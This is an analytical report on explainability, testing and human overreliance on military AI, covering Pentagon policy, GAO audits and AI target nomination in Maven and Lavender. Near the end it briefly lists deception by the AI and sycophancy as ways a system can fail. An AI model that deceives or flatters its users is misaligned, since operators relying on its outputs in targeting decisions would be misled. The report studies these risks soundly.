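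In experiments with 1,372 participants, people accepted a chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Steven Shaw and his colleagues, who ran the experiments, call adopting a machine's judgment as one's own "cognitive surrender." PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* contrasts this with using a calculator, where the person still does the reasoning.

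Nicolas Spatola, a social psychologist, found a benefit from explanations that appears only over time. In his 2024 experiment, as Buijsman describes it, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers came to rely on the chatbot more. When Spatola made it less accurate, they kept relying on it just as much, and those who had relied on it most did worst. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola adds that this habit made people miss even obvious errors. He warns that a government office could measure a gain in speed while its reviewers were losing the ability to notice a failure.

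Explanations lowered reliance in Spatola's experiment and raised it in Kim's. This may be because a reader can check the reasoning in a puzzle step by step, whereas an explanation of a factual answer may just add more claims to check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks need different kinds of support.

Giving people the evidence may work better than giving them an argument. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the AI, and those who used its explanations tended to report relying more. This is only a correlation, and skeptical people may be more likely to look at evidence.

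Making people generally more suspicious does not solve the problem either. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a test of three measures against overreliance on language models. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the model.

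The newest pooled results look better for explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, and the agents included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its output. The extra gain could come from better judgment, or from people trusting a strong AI more. The researchers caution that the comparison is exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

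### Whether the methods failed or explanation did

The null results may mean that explaining a system doesn't improve decisions, or that current methods don't really explain it. Buijsman, who thinks there are good reasons to require explanations, believes the problem is the methods. He points out that in some of these studies, explanations didn't make participants any better at predicting what the system would output for a new case. Someone who understood the system should be able to do that, so he thinks the experiments are weak evidence about what understanding would achieve.

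DARPA's StarCraft study gives him some support, but a large network may have no rules as neat as its planted faults.

There is also evidence against him. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which even explanations written by people increased reliance on right and wrong outputs alike. If explanations that people wrote for other people have this effect, clearer ones from machines may have it too. (A person explaining a machine's answer can only argue for the answer, however, because she doesn't know how the machine reached it.)

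An operator who can predict a system's outputs may still be unable to predict its errors. In DARPA's pneumothorax study, radiologists often predicted the algorithm's outputs but still approved many of its errors. To lower *f*₀, an operator needs to know something that the system missed or got wrong. Even a perfect account of the system's reasoning shows her only how it reached its answer, so she needs her own knowledge or a second source to recognize the omission or mistake.

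Buijsman may be right about future methods, but that matters little to an agency choosing a system today, because the available feature displays are the kind these experiments tested.

### From paid volunteers to trained operators

Most of these participants were people doing short online tasks for a few dollars. They had no special training, and nobody was hurt if they were wrong. Trained operators might do better or worse.

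The bird identification results suggest that expertise helps. *AutoAnalysis* also found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants, although the 2024 analysis found no significant difference by type of participant. But experienced recruiters using Dell'Acqua's perfect AI got about 84% of decisions right, compared with 87% for less experienced ones, because they overruled it more often.

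Training people to use a tool can also make their answers worse. Buijsman describes an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom had help from OpenAI's GPT-4. On a business problem that the model handled badly, consultants with the model gave answers 23% worse than those of consultants without it. The drop was 29% for those who had been briefly trained to use the model and 16% for those who hadn't.

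Higher stakes have mixed effects. Bonuses made people more careful in the maze experiments. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) tested how bonuses, penalties and time limits affected people's judgments of hotel reviews, and found that pressure could improve or worsen their use of the AI. An officer under fire has much more reason to be careful than a volunteer earning 50 cents, but also much less time to decide.

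The experiments are also short. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mainly tested measures like forced reflection within single sessions. An operator may use the same system for years, and her skills can fade over that time. MIT Media Lab's *Your brain on AI* describes a study in which people who had used an AI to identify fake news were 15% worse at it without the AI than they had been at the start, though about a quarter of them felt they had improved.

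The numbers in these experiments are therefore no basis for predicting how an intelligence analyst or a targeting officer will perform. The effort of checking probably matters for them too, since it mattered for professional recruiters as well as volunteers. If checking an output takes as long as doing the work from scratch, a busy operator has the same reason as a volunteer to skip the check.

The alternative is to measure the operators. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland defense and intelligence laboratory, recommends testing the person and the machine as one system, under the conditions in which they will work. Estimating *f*₀ this way is slow because only the AI's errors provide data. With a 99% accurate system, evaluators would need about 10,000 ordinary cases to observe 100 errors. Planting errors saves time, but operators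 who see a mistake every few minutes are likely to be more alert than those who see one a week.

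## What the Pentagon requires before it fields AI

Official US military procedure already calls for testing people and machines together. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes two kinds of testing for Air Force systems. In developmental testing, evaluators check whether a system meets its contract and reaches its main performance targets. In operational testing, people similar to its future users try to carry out a mission with it in the conditions where it is meant to be used. A detector could pass developmental testing by finding 95% of the vehicles in a set of photographs, but fail operational testing because the soldiers using it believe its false alarms.

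Both kinds measure results. Since 2020 the Pentagon has also required some understanding of how its AI works. This has mostly meant understanding the system as a whole rather than the reasons for each output.

### The 2020 principles

The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, after an advisory board spent 15 months developing them. According to the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, one of the principles is that AI must be "traceable," so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology" and of how engineers develop it and how it operates. The principle also calls for auditable methods, data sources and design documents.

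This principle amounts to good records plus some training, and a black-box model could meet it without anyone knowing why it flagged a particular truck. Whoever applies the principle also has wide latitude to interpret "relevant" and "appropriate". For a gunner, an appropriate understanding could come from a day's training on the weather that causes sensor errors.

Answer quality comes under a separate principle, "reliable." AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses," and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. This suits a vehicle detector but is much harder to apply to a chatbot, because an officer can ask it about subjects as different as fuel consumption and a foreign general's intentions.

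NATO gave explanation more prominence in its 2021 principles by naming one of them "Explainability and Traceability." Its wording is close to that of the American principle. Under this principle, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, partly through testing and validation.

### What the weapons directive adds

The Pentagon explicitly requires explainability for some weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that select or engage targets with some independence from their operators. Designers must choose technologies and data that can be inspected and audited and are "explainable by relevant personnel," to a degree that fits the harm an unintended attack could do.

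The word "by" means that certain people must be able to explain the technology. An engineer with good documentation might be able to do that even if the weapon never displays an explanation. For operators, the directive instead requires an interface that shows which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, and gives clear feedback on the system's status.

The testing rules are more detailed. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and must retest it after changes. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from these approvals, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. If engineers later change the algorithms substantially, the weapon may need both approvals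 again.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* correctly reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI, but the directive does make the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) responsible for guidance on how to test AI in weapons. The CDAO must also help turn the 2020 principles into "concrete, testable requirements."

The directive applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover a program that answers an intelligence analyst's questions, even if one of the answers leads to a strike. The 2020 principles still apply to such a program, but they don't contain the word "explainable."

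### Justified confidence

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise the government, offered a way to combine tests and explanations. It wanted agencies to develop and field AI only with "justified confidence," a phrase the CDAO has also used. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* takes the phrase from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and calls for stronger grounds when people depend more on a system.

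In practice, the grounds consist of an argument and the evidence for it. Suppose an army claims that a detector will find at least 90% of enemy trucks in a certain desert. The main evidence is a test on desert images. But the test supports the claim only if those images resemble the ones the detector will receive in the field, so the army also needs records of where the test images came from. Explanations can also serve as evidence. If highlighted pixels show that the detector responds to tire tracks in the sand, the argument fails for trucks on paved roads, even if the test score was high.

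The commission treated an explanation as one kind of evidence among several. It recommended research on explainability as part of making AI robust, so that users could better tell whether a system was working as intended, but it did not make an explanation a condition for fielding a system.

Testing alone is weak evidence that a system rarely fails. If the system's true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate of wrongful attacks is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error, and the result would hold only for the conditions they tested. Few programs can run that many realistic trials, and test data is even scarcer in nuclear security work.

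The commission also concluded that the Pentagon's traditional testing was not good enough for AI and that agencies had no common measures of whether a system would perform as intended. It wanted continuous testing, and new tests whenever someone moved a system to a different setting. It left commanders to decide case by case how much confidence in a system is enough. That is reasonable, but it means "justified confidence" sets no fixed threshold that a system could fail to meet.

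### How testers can measure each property

The CDAO's 2024 framework for testing AI models lists explainability alongside robustness, drift and uncertainty. Drift is a model's gradual loss of accuracy as real-world conditions become less like its training data. Testers have well-established ways to measure most of these properties.

| Property | A common way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Compare outputs with the ground truth, counting misses and false alarms separately |
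| Robustness | Blur the images or add snow and camouflage, then record how far the score falls |
| Drift | Compare new data from the field with the training data, and score a fresh sample at intervals |
| Uncertainty | Group outputs by stated confidence and check how often each group is right |
| Explainability | Delete the pixels an explanation highlights and see whether the output changes; ask users to predict the system's next output |

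Explainability differs from the first four rows, which produce figures that a program manager can write into a contract, such as a maximum drop in accuracy when it snows. Its two tests measure different things and can give conflicting results, since an explanation can be faithful and still not help a user predict anything.

When explainability is one of five properties on a list, a manager who is short of time can therefore report good figures for the other four and leave explainability blank, and the report will look nearly complete. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the British government's testing framework for public bodies, carries a similar risk because it lists transparency with accuracy and fairness among the qualities to evaluate in a model.

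### Kenney's case for explanations and Martell's for evaluation

Officials who have worked on military AI disagree about which property matters most. In May 2022 Thomas Kenney, then chief data officer of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida that explainability would be "absolutely essential." According to C4ISRNET, he wanted the algorithm itself to explain its decisions to its user. He compared this to expecting a Navy SEAL team to explain its decisions after a deployment. At the time, he said, the military was asking the engineer why he had coded the algorithm that way.

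Kenney was right that asking the engineer is a poor substitute. An engineer who trains a neural network doesn't write the rule it ends up using, so he may not know why it made a particular decision. The SEAL comparison also makes sense for reviews after a mission, when there is time to read.

His main reason, though, was that he expected future wars to move so fast that AI systems would make decisions with each other, perhaps with no human in charge. He thought the US could not win such a war if the systems could not explain those decisions to one another. This is a weak argument for explanations that people can understand, because in his scenario nobody has time to read them. A machine that receives a target from another machine mainly needs the location, the time of the observation and a well-calibrated confidence estimate. An explanation might help it catch a mistake, but only if the explanation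 accurately reflects how the first machine chose the target and the second machine has information that the first one lacked.

Craig Martell, the first head of the CDAO, emphasizes checking results. At an aerospace conference in January 2026, he argued that nobody can have AI "without knowing whether you're getting the answer right or wrong," as Censer reported in Aerospace America. He called AI "just a statistical technology" that sometimes works, given the right data and the right use. He also complained that industry had "punted the evaluation" to its customers, and asked the audience to imagine delivering an F-35 fighter and leaving the buyer to find out whether it worked.

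Martell was by then chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, so the comparison makes his employer look good. It is also a little unfair to AI companies. A fighter's maker can test it against a specification, but a company that sells a general-purpose language model doesn't know what a given headquarters will ask, so it can't measure how often the model will answer correctly there. Someone has to test the model on that headquarters' own questions. Martell seems to accept this, since he also wants the military to train its people to evaluate when and where AI is useful.

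The experiments on reliance support Martell's priority for operators, because explanations often failed to help people reject wrong outputs. But his standard requires a way to check whether an answer was right. When a system forecasts how an enemy will react to a new kind of attack, there may be no earlier cases to score. Testers then have to judge the reasoning and assumptions instead, which is closer to what Kenney was asking for.

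### Where explainability went in 2026

The Pentagon's 2026 strategy emphasizes speed rather than explainability or answer quality. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a six-page memorandum signed on January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and wrote that "speed wins." The title uses the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. Vendors' newest models should be ready for deployment within 30 days of public release, and the department is to make this a primary criterion when buying them.

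The words "explainable" and "accuracy" do not appear in the memorandum. The nearest phrase to "explainable" is "interpretable results," in one line about a project on deterring adversaries, and it seems to refer to the effects of deterrence, not to the workings of a model. Hegseth did ask for benchmarks of "model objectivity" within 90 days, and he wants models that give "objectively truthful responses." Truthfulness is part of answer quality, but the passage is about removing ideological tuning, so the benchmarks may test for political slant more than for accuracy on military tasks such as counting tanks.

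Hegseth mentioned testing mainly as an obstacle. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating blockers. He could have meant removing whatever holds up testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding," which suggests that testing policy is one of the blockers. Elsewhere he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The board can't waive operational testing of major weapon programs, which Congress requires by statute, but it could waive the requirements in Directive 3000.09, which is only department policy.

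Hegseth told the CDAO to measure each system's usage and its effect on the mission instead of its test scores. Funding increases will depend largely on these figures, so a program manager who wants a larger budget has a reason to raise both. Mission impact could be an excellent measure of answer quality. If a maintenance program predicts which helicopters will break down, and fewer break down, its answers were good enough. Usage is a worse measure, because it counts an operator who accepts wrong outputs the same as one who accepts correct ones.

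President Trump's June 2026 order on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, is more careful about testing. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," and defines each word. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions vary, including outside those the designers intended. Both are parts of answer quality. Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods. He also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress pays for it.

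This order, too, omits explainability, along with transparency and interpretability. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it, which doesn't require knowing why it produced them. "Steerability," the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, comes closer to requiring an explanation. Engineers may need some understanding of a model's workings to steer it well, but they can also steer it through further training, without an explanation.

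The order bars vendors from materially changing a system that forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Trump's stated aim was to stop companies from disabling or degrading military AI, but the rule also helps testers because it prevents a vendor from quietly replacing the version they measured with an untested one.

Leaving a word out of the newer texts did not repeal the older ones. The 2020 principles remained the basis of the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" program in October 2026. Directive 3000.09 is less secure, because Trump ordered an update within 90 days and told Hegseth to make it consistent with the new policy. That policy does not require Hegseth to keep the clause on explanation. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July.

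Trump also made commanders at every level accountable, which Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes as personal accountability. That passage sets out obligations on censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. It does not cover a commander who acts on a wrong answer, although other military law may.

### What testers can do in 30 days

If the Pentagon had given up explanations in order to measure answers better, the experiments would offer some support for that decision. But the 30-day target also makes answers harder to measure, and how much harder depends on what has to be tested.

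Testing a model alone is feasible. Suppose the current model answers 90% of an agency's questions correctly, and the agency wants to know whether the new one answers only 88% correctly. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, it needs a separate random sample of about 3,800 questions for each model. If the agency already has questions with known answers, a computer can score the new model within a day or so. If experts have to grade each answer, at five minutes apiece, the new model's sample takes about 320 hours, which is two months of work for one expert or 30 days for two.

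Testing the model together with its operators is much more expensive. If the model is 99% accurate, observing 100 errors would take 10,000 cases, which would occupy five analysts for 20 working days at 100 cases a day each. This would produce an estimate of how often the analysts accept the model's errors, with a margin of up to ten percentage points either way. The department could do this for a few systems on which lives depend, but not for hundreds of uses every time a company releases a model. The results for one model also may not apply to the next.

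New conditions are the hardest part to hurry. If the question is how a detector performs in snow, testers need snow.

Hegseth's alternative is to give operators the system, collect their feedback within days and send out corrections. This has merit because real use exposes problems that test designers didn't think of, and a slow test is useless if the model is obsolete by the time it ends. The approach works when users can see that an output is wrong, such as a supply order for the wrong base, but it works badly for an intelligence assessment that nobody can check for a year. Operators who rely on a system too much are also the least likely to report its errors.

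Hegseth wanted rapid updates "across all echelons" and made no exception for high-consequence decisions. A safer policy would set the pace of updates according to how the AI is used. A new model that drafts emails needs very little testing. For a weapon, the 2023 directive already calls for new tests after a change, and the Pentagon can meet the 30-day target only if it shortens those tests, waives them or has them ready in advance.

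### What the auditors found

Most of this depends on having people to write the test methods and check that units use them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the Pentagon's Responsible AI program in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a small division within the CDAO that is meant to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026.

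CDAO officials told the auditors that they did not expect to fill the vacancies during a reorganization, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still unfinished. The working group that coordinates the program did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the group a charter and address the staffing problem.

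GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, such as the Army and Cyber Command, about one use of AI each. Seven answered that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether anyone would. Four had not identified any operational risks. For four of the ten uses, respondents said no requirements matched the department's own principles for responsible AI. Ten cases can't show how common these gaps are among the 378 uses of AI the department had counted by February 2026.

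The survey ran in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, so the strategy can't have caused these gaps. It did add work for an office that was already short of people. But Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy chief, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that moving the CDAO under the department's research chief had helped it work much faster.

Secrecy and contracts make both requirements harder to meet. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, reports that the Air Force complained of proprietary models whose makers did not reveal enough about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An officer can't have an "appropriate understanding" of training data that the vendor won't describe, and a tester can't easily tell whether the test questions were in it. The Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible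 AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much of the most consequential work is done.

The Pentagon could ask vendors for more when it buys AI. In a separate report on AI purchases, GAO found that officials at four agencies, including the Defense Department, were not prepared to collect lessons from their purchases because no policy required it. Those lessons would have included which contract terms on testing and data rights had worked. Without them, each office that buys a model has to work out for itself what test results to demand from the vendor, possibly in only a month.

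## AI that nominates military targets

Maven Smart System is software that helps US forces find, choose and strike targets. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program to apply AI to drone video and other surveillance. Google was the program's first partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took over. The AI proposes targets and a person decides whether to attack, so the decision depends heavily on what that person can find out in the time available.

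*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Maven combines feeds from drones, satellites and radar with written reports. Computer vision models, trained on large amounts of aerial video, mark objects such as vehicles. The software shows these detections and the other intelligence on a single display, tracks the objects, and analyzes how people and vehicles usually move. More recently, the military added a language model. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize targets.

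Testers can score a label such as "truck" against ground truth, but not a target's place in a ranking, because the target's value depends on what the commander wants to achieve and how the enemy will respond.

### What the operator has to know

The main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The US has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as binding custom. The rule of distinction allows attacks on fighters and on military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military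 advantage. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target.

An operator therefore has three questions to answer before approving a nomination.

| Question | Example of an answer | How anyone can score it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | A van | Before use, on images whose contents testers know |
| May forces lawfully attack it? | Yes, it is carrying fighters | Sometimes afterward, if someone finds out who was inside; part of the answer is a legal judgment |
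| What harm to civilians should they expect? | None, because the road is empty | After the strike, if someone counts the casualties; whether the harm was excessive remains a judgment |

A system can detect an object correctly and still contribute to a deadly mistake. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm laborers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and, Shabibi reports, never released the results of a second review. If the survivor is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and the error was about who was in it, so an explanation highlighting the pixels that looked like a vehicle would not have helped the commander.

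Even if a targeting staff answered each of the three questions correctly 95% of the time, about 143 of every 1,000 nominations would contain at least one error, assuming the errors were independent.

The published accuracy figures mostly concern the first question, and they are old. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. Current vision models are probably much better.

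For language models, Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. These rates are a poor guide to Maven because the models tested are out of date and the benchmark tests what a model remembers, whereas in Maven a model can work from intelligence reports that the software supplies.

### A thousand targets in 24 hours

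The US and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that Claude, working through Maven, generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in that time. Proposing a target is much less serious than bombing one, so these claims are not equivalent. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry also cite Manson's book *Project Maven* for a rate of 5,000 targets in a single day.

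At such a rate, the time available to review each target depends on staffing. If *R* reviewers are on duty around the clock and *N* targets arrive each day, each target gets 1,440*R*/*N* minutes of one person's attention. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the output of roughly 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The table therefore includes a case with 20 reviewers, although the number who worked on Iran could have been very different.

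| Reviewers on duty | 340 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 minutes | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 85 minutes | 29 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 50 | 212 minutes | 72 minutes | 14 minutes |

These times are upper limits because they assume reviewers take no meal breaks, never wait for images to load and never discuss a case with a colleague. If two people have to review every target, the times halve. Twenty-nine minutes might be plenty for an isolated radar station, but it is short for a building in a town, where a reviewer needs recent images, some evidence of who uses the building, and an estimate of how many people will be nearby during the strike.

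Armies also prepare target lists long before a war, so analysts may have already reviewed many of the 1,000 targets without time pressure. That would make the first day's pace less alarming, but even a careful review can be out of date by the time of the strike.

The campaign's worst known error came on the first day, when a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. O'Connor reports that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organizations, and that accounts of the cause mention outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders can't tell how much the AI contributed. Overwhelmed crews have made comparable mistakes without AI. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

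If old intelligence was the cause, an explanation of the model's reasoning might have made little difference, since it could have accurately described that reasoning and still cited an outdated record. The date of the record would have been more useful. A reviewer can read a date in a second, and one who sees that the newest evidence for a target is several years old knows what to check. Showing the date provides traceability and, like the highlighted routes in the maze experiments, makes the answer easier to verify.

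Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards." In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them. The checks he proposes would produce the data missing for the third question in the table. If investigators compared the expected and actual casualties of several hundred strikes, they could learn whether the estimates were calibrated.

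The evidence so far does not show that faster targeting is also more careful. Shabibi analyzed US operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The increase can't be attributed to the software, because other things also changed in those years and the number of strikes Maven aided in its early theaters is classified.

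Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argues that these systems serve mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and don't address whether more strikes will bring victory. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November.

### Lavender and approval by sample

Israeli officers reportedly accepted a whole list generated by a system called Lavender because a sample of it was mostly right. Yuval Abraham described the system in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

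About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then approved general use of the list. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition.

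If the officers' account is right, the sample was a reasonable way to estimate the list's accuracy. With 90% of 300 names correct, the true accuracy would probably lie between 87% and 93%. But a 10% error rate among 37,000 people is 3,700 people, and the sample doesn't identify them. That was the reviewer's job, and at 20 seconds per name, one officer could get through the entire list in 26 eight-hour days. Checking that the target was a man would catch a woman listed by mistake, but it would miss a man who had been given a militant's old phone, one of the errors the officers described.

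The 90% figure was also less reliable than it appears. The staff who checked the names could compare them only with intelligence, so some of their own answers may have been wrong. The figure applied to a particular cutoff score, and the officers said the cutoff moved as commanders wanted more or fewer targets. A lower cutoff adds people the system rated as less likely to be militants, so accuracy should fall. The sample also concerned only membership in an armed group. For civilian harm, the officers described fixed allowances of up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, which replace the case-by-case judgment that proportionality requires.

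An explanation of a single output could help here. If the screen showed that a man's score depended mainly on a phone, an officer could find out when the man got it, though that would take much longer than 20 seconds.

### Wood and the Red Cross on explanations for operators

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that people overrate explanations on the battlefield. He starts with autonomous weapons, many of which have existed for decades and contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radio signals typical of enemy radar, and a ship's close-in gun fires at incoming objects based mainly on their speed and heading. Soldiers use such weapons responsibly if they know when the weapons work and when they don't. They learn this in training and don't need to be engineers.

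Wood extends the argument to AI that nobody can fully explain, comparing it to animals in combat roles. A handler can't fully explain a dog's behavior but, after enough time with the dog, can predict it and respond. In Wood's view, explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or investigate its failures, while the people who deploy it need predictable behavior and a well-practiced team. He adds that an explainable system may seem safer than it is, which could make its users careless. The experiments on reliance give that worry some support.

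The argument works well for a missile or a vehicle detector. It is harder to apply to Maven's rankings, because people learn to predict a system by seeing many of its outputs and learning which were wrong. A dog's handler gets that feedback every day, but an analyst who approves a building in a distant city as a target may never learn who was inside. A dog also stays the same from week to week, whereas the Pentagon wants to adopt new models within 30 days of release. In May 2026, it expanded the list of AI vendors authorized for its most secret networks from one to eight.

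Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems conservatively, missing some real targets to avoid false ones. That assumption fails if commanders lower the cutoff when they want more targets, as Lavender's users reportedly did. Predictability wouldn't protect civilians in that case, because an operator could correctly predict that the system would nominate many of them.

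The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants explainability to be a legal requirement for autonomous weapons. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) links this position to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Commanders can't limit an attack to lawful targets if they can't anticipate what the weapon will do.

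The ICRC and Wood disagree less than they seem to, since both want the user to be able to predict what the weapon will do. The ICRC position concerns explaining a weapon's effects, and a commander might be able to do that from test results and training without knowing how the software reached each decision. But the ICRC also wants explainability and traceability, while Wood would accept good predictions alone.

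Another ICRC proposal would reduce the need for either. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and returns to ordinary service by the afternoon. A tank's military status doesn't change in this way, so recognizing the object is most of the work of establishing that it is a lawful target. In effect, the proposal would confine autonomous attacks to cases in which a test score measures most of what matters, although someone would still have to estimate the harm to people nearby.

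### Whether test results can replace an explanation

Lawyers face a similar problem when they review a new weapon, which Additional Protocol I requires its parties to do. William Boothby, a retired deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results are enough if nobody knows how the system produces its answers. He worries that the system may reach right answers for wrong reasons, and that the same logic could later produce a disastrous answer. The network that recognized wolves by the snow behind them is a harmless example.

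Boothby offers more questions than conclusions, but he expects governments to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. They would set a required level for each use and measure systems against it. He suggests that on a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use nuclear weapons might require a ten, and most uses of force would require a high score. Commanders could then assume that a system their government had issued was lawful within the limits the review set.

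That answer is workable for a single-purpose detector. Testers would reproduce the kind of data and tasks the system will face, and engineers could use explanations to look for wrong reasons before anyone fields it. This use fits Wood's view of whom explanations are for. The answer is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Boothby says testers need a complete list of what can make a system misperform, including bias, hacking, a misunderstood task, deception by the AI and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Nobody has such a list for a model that can take on almost any task in writing.

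He also responds to the objection that people make mistakes too, arguing that investigators can identify and understand a person's error and learn from it, which may not be possible in time, or at all, with AI. This is only partly convincing, because people's accounts of their own judgments are often unreliable. Software is also easier to investigate in one respect. If the military has kept the inputs and the exact version of the model, investigators can run the case again with one fact changed, which they can't do with an exhausted officer.

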